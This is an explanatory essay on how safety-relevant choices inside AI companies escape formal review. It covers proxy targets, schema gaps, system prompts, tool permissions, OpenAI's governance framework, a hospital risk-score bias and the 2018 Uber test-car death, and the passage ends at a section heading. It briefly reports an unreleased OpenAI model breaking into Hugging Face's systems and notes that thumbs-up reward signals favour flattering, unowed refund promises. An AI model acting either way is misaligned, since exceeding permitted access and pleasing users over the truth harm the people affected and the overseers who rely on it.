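# Where safety-relevant decisions are made inside companies that build AI products

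## How an AI product gets made, and where review is supposed to happen

An AI product is software in which a trained model does part of the work, such as answering a customer's question or steering a car. Between the first idea and the release, people at the company make many choices that determine much of the product's later behavior. Officially, companies make decisions about safety in formal review, a scheduled assessment by people with a mandate to approve, change or stop a product on grounds of risk. But any choice that changes how likely or how severe harm is counts as a safety-relevant decision, even if the people making it think they are only discussing a budget or a data format.

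### One product, from idea to release

Suppose an electricity company wants an assistant to answer customers' messages about bills, power cuts and late payments. It licenses a language model (a system that produces replies after training on large amounts of text) from an outside developer and adapts it. Real companies differ in their job titles and in the order of the work.

Executives begin with a purpose, in this case a cheaper call center. A product manager, who is responsible for what the product does and for whom, has to turn that purpose into something a computer can count. The company cares whether the assistant solved the customer's problem. Its database doesn't record that, but it does record who called within the next seven days. So engineers build a small model that predicts, from a customer's first message, whether the assistant can handle the matter without a follow-up call,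 and that sends only the doubtful cases to human staff. "No call within seven days" is now the target variable, the quantity or label that the model predicts. It is also a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the organization cares about, so a customer who gave up without calling counts as a success. The choice is recorded in a line of a planning document and a database query.

Next, an engineer and the product manager have to list the kinds of request that customers make. They might settle on billing, outage, moving house, payment difficulty and "other". This is a schema choice, which fixes the categories, fields, labels, formats or permitted actions that a system works with. Suppose the list has no entry for customers who depend on medical equipment at home. Data labelers, who often work for an outside contractor, sort thousands of old conversations into the listed categories and put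 a message about a ventilator under "outage". A labeler who notices the gap may have nobody to tell. The research review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) found that studies consistently report few channels for labelers to question their instructions. The record of this step is a labeling guide and a large file of labels, and neither is likely to explain why a category is missing.

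Next, engineers adjust the language model with a reward signal, a score that makes some responses more likely. They could base it on customers' thumbs-up ratings, grades by experienced staff, or the length of the conversation. Thumbs-up ratings favor replies that please customers, such as a promise of a refund, even when the company doesn't owe one. The record of the engineers' decision is a few numbers in a configuration file and a log of training runs.

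The system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives a model before the user's first message, is easier to change than the model itself because it requires no retraining. The product manager or an engineer writes it, perhaps with a sentence from the legal department, and can rewrite it in an afternoon. An instruction such as "Do not offer a human agent until the customer has asked twice" usually saves money, but it also delays help for a customer whose ventilator has lost power. The revision history will show when the instruction was added and under whose account, but it may not show why.

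If the assistant can act as well as reply, engineers also set its tool permissions, the rules on which outside functions or data an AI agent may use and with whose approval. They decide whether it may read a payment history, set up an installment plan, or order a disconnection, and whether a human has to confirm the disconnection. Each confirmation requires a screen and an employee to watch it, so convenience favors broad permissions. The permissions are in access settings that few people outside the engineering team open.

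Before release, the company judges the product against launch criteria, a set of tests and measures usually drawn up by the product manager and the data scientists. They might require correct answers to 95% of a set of old questions, followed by an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the team compares their behavior with everyone else's. If the team again measures success by phone calls, the customer who gave up again counts as a success, this time as evidence that the product is ready. Some criteria are launch-blocking, meaning that a single failure stops the release until somebody resolves it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), on the model GPT-6 Astra, includes one such criterion, a "blocking" evaluation of alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) before the company's own staff may use it. Other concerns only go on a list of known issues.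 The launch checklist and the test dashboard record the results, and sometimes who waived which criteria.

An executive picks the launch date, which may depend on the winter peak in calls or a competitor's announcement. This decision is safety-relevant, even though it doesn't concern a product feature, because it determines how much time is left for testing. It may be recorded in an email or only mentioned in a meeting.

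In this story, a customer on a ventilator waits because of a target, a missing category, a sentence in the prompt and a short test period. Several people settled these in different weeks, and none of them decided that such a customer should wait. The developer of the underlying model made other choices that the electricity company cannot see. According to Deng and colleagues, firms that build applications often know little about the design decisions inside the models they rely on, while the model's developer may lack data on how people use the application.

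### Formal review on paper

An ethics board or responsible AI committee brings together people from departments such as law, engineering and policy to examine products against the company's principles. The studies from 2024 and 2025 in the review by Deng and colleagues describe such steering committees, along with mandatory checklists, internal audits and risk thresholds that a tool must meet before deployment. Some researchers propose going further, with algorithm review boards modeled on the institutional review boards that approve research on human subjects. The reviewed studies suggest that such boards are fairly rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in ordinary development work.

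The developers of the most capable models also publish frontier safety frameworks, policies on how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Twelve companies have issued one since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organization METR, lists recurring parts: thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and protections at deployment.

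OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is unusually explicit about who makes safety decisions. In December 2023, in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it created a Safety Advisory Group to prepare the company's leadership and board for those decisions. The second version (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold in an area if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens an unprecedented route.

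OpenAI staff run automated tests on a model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group reads the report and either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deeper study. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could occur, the protections against each possibility and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing or find the protections insufficient. After receiving the group's recommendation, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in OpenAI's word. Leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. A committee of the board of directors can review decisions, and the board may reverse them. The power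 to stop a release therefore lies with the chief executive and the board, not with the specialists who read the reports.

This division of roles still stood in May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators in California and the European Union, referred readers to the same appendix of the older framework for the rules on deployment. OpenAI (2026), announcing the companion, called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI is now revising the older framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another, Astra, had shown early signs that it might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its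 safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still used the second version's definition of the Critical threshold almost word for word. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, so the framework has had a practical effect. Neither of OpenAI's two posts mentions moving the final decision away from leadership, though a new version could do so.

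Most AI products never reach this procedure. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework covers a release only if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. In 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the definition, and left it to usage policies and its written rules for model behavior. Other staff handle harms that fall short of the definition. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, described platform safety teams that write the usage policies, monitor the models in use and take enforcement action. The electricity company's assistant, with its vulnerable customers and missing category, would at most fall to teams like these and to whatever review the electricity company runs itself.

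Other developers are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases like "as appropriate" even for major steps such as pausing development, and an outsider could not tell who held the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores cover only written commitments. Even where laws now require these documents, they do not show on their own whether a company does more or less than it promised.

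OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a program, begun in November 2026, that also brings in outsiders. Four organizations, including METR, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Deng and colleagues had cautioned that evaluators are not truly independent when the company funds or commissions their work, because it then controls the terms.

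### What 161 studies of practice found

The review by Deng and colleagues is the broadest attempt to find out how far this reaches the people who build the products. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies, from 2019 to August 2025, in which researchers questioned or observed people who work on AI in industry. Many of the participants were responsible AI practitioners, employees whose job is to find and reduce harms from their company's products. Others were engineers, designers or data scientists without that title.

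The reviewers see progress in several areas. In studies from before 2023, developers had often never considered fairness or explainability part of their work, and those who tested for bias did so on their own initiative, sometimes after what one study called "water cooler conversations". Later studies describe dedicated roles, in-house testing procedures and documentation that counts toward an employee's performance targets. Some teams now look for bias while still formulating the problem. Early research also reported decoupling, a lasting gap between a company's stated policy and its daily practice, but the reviewers find that firms have since turned loose principles into firmer internal rules.

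Much of this evidence comes from what practitioners say about themselves, and awareness is the easiest thing to claim in an interview. One study in the review is stronger than most because the researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023. They perceived a broad shift toward taking AI ethics seriously, but the study did not measure what their companies shipped.

More than 120 of the 161 papers, from the earliest to those of 2025, report that companies give responsible AI work less priority than building and releasing products. The teams doing this work are short-staffed, and the schedules that product teams set often leave them time only for a superficial check. Company leaders resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch. A similar number of papers find that even the people responsible for the work lack training in it. Some apply every fairness metric in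 a toolkit without knowing what each one measures. These problems are worse at small companies, since few can spare anyone for the work.

In more than 100 papers, researchers describe tools and guidelines as too abstract for development work, and many also note that the tools concentrate on a finished model's outputs. Earlier stages, such as labeling or choosing input data, get little support. In several papers, researchers call for companies to document how they formulated the problem, which data they selected and what they assumed, which suggests that many do not. A reviewer who receives test results for the electricity company's assistant would see how well it predicts "no call within seven days", but the paperwork may not cover whether that was a sensible thing to predict.

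The two halves of the review can be reconciled, because a company may hire specialists, adopt checklists and convene a committee without much changing its product decisions. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance. They compare it with what legal scholars found after the United States passed antidiscrimination law, when firms built up personnel procedures that courts took as evidence of good faith even where practice had not changed. They suggest that the same may already be happening with AI. Their warning rests on an analogy, and most of the studies they reviewed were not designed to test it.

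The review itself warrants some caution. Five of its nine authors are affiliated with Microsoft Research, and all nine have written studies of the kind it covers. The studies' participants are mostly Western, but the review gives conflicting figures. In one passage, 130 of the 161 studies include people from the United States, while in another the US share is about 38%. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Most of the research concerns older predictive systems, and the reviewers say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. They also list roles that research has neglected, including the product managers, lawyers and executives who, in the imagined company, chose the target, approved the prompt and set the date.

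### What each kind of evidence can show

The methods behind the 161 studies explain part of that gap. Interviews were used in 106 of them, with an average of 27 participants, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and asks about what they are doing, and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good for learning about people's reasons and frustrations, and they let a researcher compare many companies, including from the perspective of their ethics staff. But they depend on what a person remembers, thinks worth mentioning and feels free to disclose. If a researcher asked the electricity company's product manager about safety decisions, the manager would probably not mention the list of request categories, because nobody thought of it as a safety decision.

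An ethnographer, a researcher who spends months inside an organization, might have been in the room when the team drew up that list. Ethnography is the best way to catch decisions that aren't labeled as safety decisions, but it is slow, usually covers one firm or team, and needs the company's permission. Companies that let a researcher sit with engineers seldom let them into executives' meetings, and people may behave differently when a guest is watching.

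Leaks and insider accounts can provide information about the executives, but somebody chose what to pass on, and outsiders often cannot check it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July; OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the two sides disagree about what happened or about what counts as disbanding. Named insiders are easier to assess than anonymous ones, though they too have interests. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's oversight bodies in October 2026, shortly after it had dismissed them from their safety and alignment jobs. They said they feared that former colleagues no longer dared to speak openly. They know the work at first hand, but they also have a stake in how others see their dismissal.

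Court filings can reveal things no interviewee would volunteer, such as a remark about a release date, because one side in a lawsuit can force the other to hand over emails and internal documents, and witnesses testify under oath. But a complaint is one party's argument, and its lawyers pick the passages that help their client. A judge may keep the rest under seal, and many cases settle before any court establishes the facts.

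A post-mortem, a company's own account of a failure, is usually the best source on the technical chain of events because nobody else has the logs. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or every use of a model with tools. The company did not say who had decided what to monitor, when they had decided it, or whether anyone had objected. Companies write post-mortems partly to reassure, and they tend to describe systems more readily than people. An official accident investigator, with legal powers to obtain evidence and no product to defend, can go further, but Deng and colleagues point out that AI development lacks the structured incident reviews that other safety-critical industries have.

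Lawsuits, post-mortems and many leaks are also biased because they usually begin with something that went wrong. If a labeler at the electricity company had found someone to tell, and the product manager had added a category for medical equipment in the second week, there would have been no injury, lawsuit or story. Such evidence can establish that a decision outside formal review contributed to a particular harm, but not how often such decisions go well or how often a reviewer would have caught the ones that did not.

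## Choosing what to predict: a car-finance team and a hospital risk score

A team usually chooses its target variable before it has a model to test, so the choice leaves little for a reviewer, a court or an accident investigator to examine. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, observed one such choice unusually closely. From June to November 2017, one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, leading two projects and taking part in many others. The fieldwork included more than 400 pages of notes and more than 50 interviews with data scientists, analysts, managers and executives. Passi and Barocas call the company DataVector and give everyone in it an invented name.

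### From "quality" to a credit score of 500

DataVector owned CarCorp, a company that sold leads to car dealers. A lead was a set of details, such as address, employment and mortgage, submitted online by somebody who wanted to buy a car on credit. CarCorp specialized in people with low credit scores (between 300 and 600, on a scale that runs to 850) or short credit histories. Its project manager, Brian, wanted to use data science to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

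People on the business side disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the applicant's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this down to whether the applicant could get financing. But dealers approve loans by different rules, so one dealer may approve an applicant whom another rejects. The team therefore first framed the task as a matching problem, in which the model would predict which dealer was most likely to finance each applicant. The target variable would be the dealer's decision.

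CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it which applicants they had approved, and they had little incentive to. The data scientists objected that they could not match applicants to dealers without this information. They told the business team to invest in collecting it, and in the meantime both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

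The team turned to credit scores. CarCorp's business analyst, Ron, explained that two applicants could have the same age, income and housing costs but very different scores, and that a dealer might be able to finance only one. Dealers who kept receiving applicants they couldn't finance would stop buying leads. US law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores without the applicants' consent, and applicants had no reason to consent for a company that did not lend money. CarCorp did have approximate ranges from partners and outside agencies for about a tenth of its leads. Ron distrusted them: "Never realistic, but we pay money, and we have this data." The analysts had struggled to predict the ranges with conventional statistics, and they hoped machine learning could predict them for the remaining leads.

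The credit score ranges did not line up. For example, one partner might use 476–525 and another 451–500. While a data scientist, Alex, was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested a single cutoff of 500 because, according to market analysis and word of mouth, a score above that greatly improved an applicant's chance of approval. Alex then no longer had to reconcile most of the ranges, and the model only had to predict whether an applicant's score was above 500. The credit score now stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for the ability to get financing, which stood in for quality.

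The team chose this last formulation because CarCorp had at least some data for it and because it made the work easier. It failed as well. Too many applicants had scores between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cutoff, and Alex's models did at best slightly better than a coin flip. Adding free tax statistics by zip code did not help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but decided against it because Alex could not tell whether the data would be useful without buying it first. Two months later the project stopped. Alex blamed the data, while Ron blamed the problem itself, since people have bad credit for thousands of reasons that no dataset captures. By then Ron was explaining why it is hard to sort people around a score of 500 instead of why it is hard to say what makes a good lead.

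### What the choice meant for borrowers

Suppose an applicant has a score of 480, and one dealer has often financed similar applicants. CarCorp would send the applicant's details to that dealer under the matching formulation, but to no one under the cutoff. Dealers would also stop seeing applicants below 500, including those they would have financed, so the cutoff could change how they lend.

Passi and Barocas point out that although matching looks fairer, a model that learns from dealers' past decisions also learns their prejudices. If a dealer has always turned away a certain kind of customer, the model will stop sending such customers. The cutoff doesn't depend on these habits, so it might bring dealers customers they would otherwise have overlooked. Which version is better depends on whether it matters more to give each applicant the best chance of a loan or to avoid repeating existing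 bias.

According to Passi and Barocas, the people involved at the company "did not explicitly debate the ethical implications" of their systems. They did debate the proxy at length, including what quality meant, which data they could trust and whether better data was worth the price. They based the choice on data supply, cost and a way of saving Alex some work, even though it would have determined which people with poor credit a dealer heard about.

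The case is limited evidence of harm because CarCorp never got a usable model, so neither version affected any borrower. Passi and Barocas inferred the fairness consequences from the two designs. Their account of the early steps also relies partly on memory, since Alex was already struggling with the cutoff in June but the quoted interviews with Brian and Ron took place in November.

### How much the target can matter

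*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study to measure the effect of such a choice. It examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a program that gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Researchers can seldom look inside such products, but this team worked with a large academic hospital and had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

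The program was meant for patients with the greatest health needs. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, based on the previous year's insurance claims. Health needs and cost are closely related, because sicker people generally need and receive more care. But cost reflects the care people get, and some get less than they need.

Two hypothetical women, Anna and Denise, are equally ill with diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anemia. Anna, who is White, sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. Denise, who is Black, can't easily leave work for appointments and has a doctor who refers her less often, so her care costs $10,200. An accurate model that doesn't use race as an input predicts roughly the same amounts for next year. If the program accepts everyone above $11,000, Anna gets a nurse and Denise does not. Denise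 would have to become sicker than Anna to qualify.

The women and their bills are invented, but the difference between the bills is close to the real average. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They suggest that the gap comes from practical obstacles, such as transport and work, and from problems in patients' dealings with the health system, including mistrust and doctors' bias. As a result, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

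The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used one cutoff and measured health by the number of chronic conditions, and no hospital has observed this result in practice.

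Human judgment didn't correct much of the bias either. Doctors saw information about every patient above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the program had instead taken the same number of patients with the worst predicted health, 29.2% would have been Black.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target variable, or label, to isolate its effect. The table shows which patients each model placed in its highest-risk 3%.

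| What the model predicted | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all patients' costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model became better at finding sick patients but somewhat worse at finding expensive ones, which is a drawback for a health system that mainly wants to control spending. Even the best of the three models stayed well below the simulated 46.5%, partly because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which a model has to predict.

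The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million of its own patient records and found the same bias: at equal risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then changed the prediction target from cost to an index that combined cost and health, keeping the existing data and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper was published, they were planning to include the improvement in a future version of the product.

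Science for the People's *Racism In, Racism Out* criticizes this remedy as a technical adjustment that ignores the structural causes of the bias. That is a little unfair to Obermeyer and colleagues, who discuss those causes in some detail, but a new label would not get Denise to the appointments she missed. It would, however, get her into the program, which was the decision the algorithm influenced.

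The manufacturer does not seem to have been careless. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost "reasonable", since the program was partly meant to save money and the rest of the industry did the same. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body for insurance mathematicians, had also compared how accurately the algorithm and nine other widely used products predicted cost, but that test could not reveal a problem with choosing cost in the first place. Even a check for racial bias could have missed the problem, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. As Passi and Barocas explain more generally, when the test data contain the same faulty label as the training data, good test results show only that the model predicts the label well.

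A reviewer can catch this by asking about the target itself. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which its developers tried out on hospital readmission models, includes the question of whether the target is "an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs". Answering it takes the model's test results and some knowledge of how patients come to receive care.

Passi and Barocas watched a team choose a target, but that target never affected anyone. Obermeyer and colleagues measured a target's effects on patients but did not see how the manufacturer chose it, who took part or whether anyone objected. Together, the studies make it reasonable to infer that people can make a choice as consequential as the hospital algorithm's in as ordinary a way as CarCorp's team did, but neither observed both the choice and its effects in the same company.

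### Do experienced teams catch bad proxies?

Passi and Barocas report similar dynamics in several of DataVector's other projects, but they picked CarCorp because the work of defining the problem was especially visible there. One team's experience can show that such choices happen this way, but not how often. A skeptic could also say that CarCorp's team was unlucky or inexperienced, and that good data scientists argue about proxies all the time.

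*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence for that reply. It reports on interviews with 15 data scientists in education and health care, who described how they had chosen target variables and worked through a practice case. Many reasoned carefully about proxies. When offered length of hospital stay as a measure of how sick a patient is, one pointed out that somebody may spend 12 hours in an emergency department because it is crowded or short of staff. Another revised the definition of an animal disease with a veterinarian 20 to 30 times. A third, who ran a team that built an essay-scoring tool, noticed that the most accurate model almost never gave the top mark. Students rewrote their essays dozens of times to get that mark, so the data scientist switched to a different measure.

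One participant even gave up a project because of its prediction target. The model was meant to flag patients in a general clinic who were at risk of celiac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. But doctors had ordered those tests only for patients who already looked ill, so its accuracy was little evidence of how it would perform on everyone else. The team could not find a workaround and dropped the project, although it had momentum and the support of several groups. The flaw did not show in the accuracy figures, and the participant noticed it only because of a personal interest in biostatistics.

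Participants in the study by Guerdan and colleagues weighed a target's validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to) against how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what it would cost and whether it would work elsewhere. Several had firm minimums for predictive performance. One would go ahead with a project only if the model scored at least 0.7 on a common measure of how well it ranks cases, where guessing scores 0.5. They had no such minimum for validity, so they were more flexible about it. In several projects they accepted a less valid target in return for better predictions or a simpler model, which the researchers call "standard erosion". One participant measured diabetic complications by kidney problems instead of heart problems, which were hard to predict. The participant would have been stricter with a model for use in a clinic, but this project was only meant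 to demonstrate a new method.

Guerdan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and required experience or graduate training in the field. Six of the 15 interviewees worked only in universities. The researchers acknowledge that less experienced teams may well do worse. People who agree to an interview about target variables also probably care about them more than most.

The reply is right that experienced people debate proxies, but CarCorp's team debated them too. Both groups mostly asked whether a target was measurable, predictable and close enough to the goal. That is a different question from who would lose out if the target was slightly wrong. A good debate about validity will sometimes answer the second question too, as it did for the students who kept rewriting their essays, but the process doesn't guarantee it.

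### What counts as a good answer

Companies that build products on a licensed language model often leave the reward signals to the model's developer, but they still have to decide what counts as a good answer, which raises the same problem. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build such products, at organizations ranging from tiny startups to very large companies, between February and May 2025. Twelve of them began with "vibe checks", trying out the system and judging by feel whether the answers were good. The researchers defend this as a sensible first step because somebody who knows the product can quickly spot faults that standard metrics miss.

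The next step is to turn such impressions into a measure. One participant, who worked on governance at a large software company, called a meeting to agree on what the company meant by quality and found that everyone had been talking about different things. They chose "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's own documents support an answer. Product managers found it the easiest option to understand, and it was the one people were "rejecting the least". They dropped relevance because it seemed too hard to measure. If the electricity company's assistant were scored on groundedness, it could get full marks for answering a customer on a ventilator with an accurate passage about billing.

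The same participant asked what the company would do about a poor groundedness score, and whether it would withdraw the product. The developers offered to "monitor for trends", and nobody answered the second question. These details all come from one person at one company, but 17 of the 19 participants had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, often because they could not tell whether the prompt, the model or the document search was causing the problem.

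Some teams work in the other direction. Another participant preferred to start by listing what must not happen, then identified the hazards that could lead to it and derived requirements and tests from those hazards. This method comes from safety engineering, and it lets a team trace a failed test to a specific requirement. Teams that use it also consider harm first, whereas CarCorp's team began with what data was available.

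An earlier study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, which van der Maden and colleagues summarize, comes closest to showing how common improvised measures are. It combined 26 interviews with 332 survey responses. Of the teams adding language models to their software, 46.5% reported choosing their metrics ad hoc, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. The survey covers one company and doesn't measure how many of these choices caused harm.

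Commercial pressure explains only part of this. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. One of the study's researchers joined the team for 12 weeks in summer 2025 and could read its messages and attend its meetings. The developers wanted "gold standard" conversations to use as training data and as a benchmark for the chatbot.

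The developers first wanted recordings of real consultations between instructors and teaching experts, but gave up on these because recording required consent and might have changed or harmed the consultations. They staged a few conversations instead, but had only four participants and found the transcripts laborious to clean. Next they built a chatbot that played an instructor, and 18 experts typed replies to it, producing more than 130 dialogues. That was still too few for training, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modeled on them. The team had no time to check the synthetic dialogues directly and tested only the chatbot it trained on them.

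The team paid its experts to help write the criteria for a good answer, in three 90-minute workshops with two experts each. But the developers had already drafted the criteria from online guides to good practice, and the experts could not see right away how a change in wording would affect the automated scores. The experts made only minor edits to the draft.

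## Object categories and braking rules: Uber's test car, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that establishes the causes of transport accidents, investigated the crash. Its investigators had the car's recordings and could follow the effects of several design choices on one person, second by second, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the hospital algorithm's effects only across thousands of patients. The main source is the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

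Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a unit of more than 1,000 people, had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo XC90. The software was unfinished, so an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

### From first detection to impact

The software classified every object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of its class and from its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The software usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as stationary.

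The radar first detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away, traveling at 44 mph in the right-hand lane. She was walking toward that lane from the median, on the car's left.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
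| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; a one-second pause in braking begins |
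| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the pause ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Whenever the class changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept the same class a little longer, it predicted that she would move along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Neither prediction had her crossing the road, although her successive positions showed that she was. The NTSB doesn't explain why Uber's engineers designed the software to discard the tracking history. They may have worried that a new class could mean a different object, for which the old positions would be misleading, but this is a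 guess.

### The goal that was missing

The software had a class for pedestrians but never assigned Herzberg to it. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it gave pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The list of possible pedestrian goals had no entry for crossing away from a crosswalk, a schema choice like the omission of medical equipment from the electricity company's list of requests.

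The investigators give no reason for the omission and don't name anyone who decided on it. People at Uber knew about jaywalkers, even though the software's designers had not accounted for them. The training staff taught operators to watch for them, using motorized dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

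### One second without braking

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required a very abrupt change in braking or braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed its planned braking for one second. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over, but the car made no sound to alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It never braked hard only to reduce the severity of a collision. These rules resemble the permissions that developers set for AI agents, because they determined what the software could do without a human.

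The pause was meant to deal with false alarms. In a November 2018 Business Insider investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees of the unit, engineers described cars that stopped because the software had classified the shadows of tree branches as moving objects. An Uber spokesperson said the cars stopped only for actual branches. Braking hard for no reason is dangerous when another vehicle is close behind. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB doesn't report how many of those followed needless braking.

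Emails obtained by Business Insider partly show how such a decision was made. In November 2017 a member of the product team circulated a document to request "rider-experience metrics" and allow one "bad experience" per ride in a year-end demonstration. Managers were also planning a ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and feared that he might cancel the project. Two days after the document was circulated, several engineers emailed that they were turning off emergency maneuvers. They argued that the maneuvers carried "real-world risk" if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention.

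Some employees suspected that the real aim was a smoother ride. The timing is consistent with that, but the engineers gave safety as their reason, and either motive would explain the change. The link between the email and the one-second rule is also an inference, because the email describes a broader ban than the final report does. Most of the employees' criticism is anonymous and dates from after the collision. If the account is right, though, a few engineers made a life-and-death decision among themselves and told their colleagues by email.

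The NTSB accepted that a pause could be technically reasonable. It objected to combining the pause with a rule against braking for a collision that the car could no longer avoid. Removing the pause alone might not have saved Herzberg. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits on force and abruptness, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The software had already lost more than four seconds by failing to predict her path.

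### The brakes the Volvo already had

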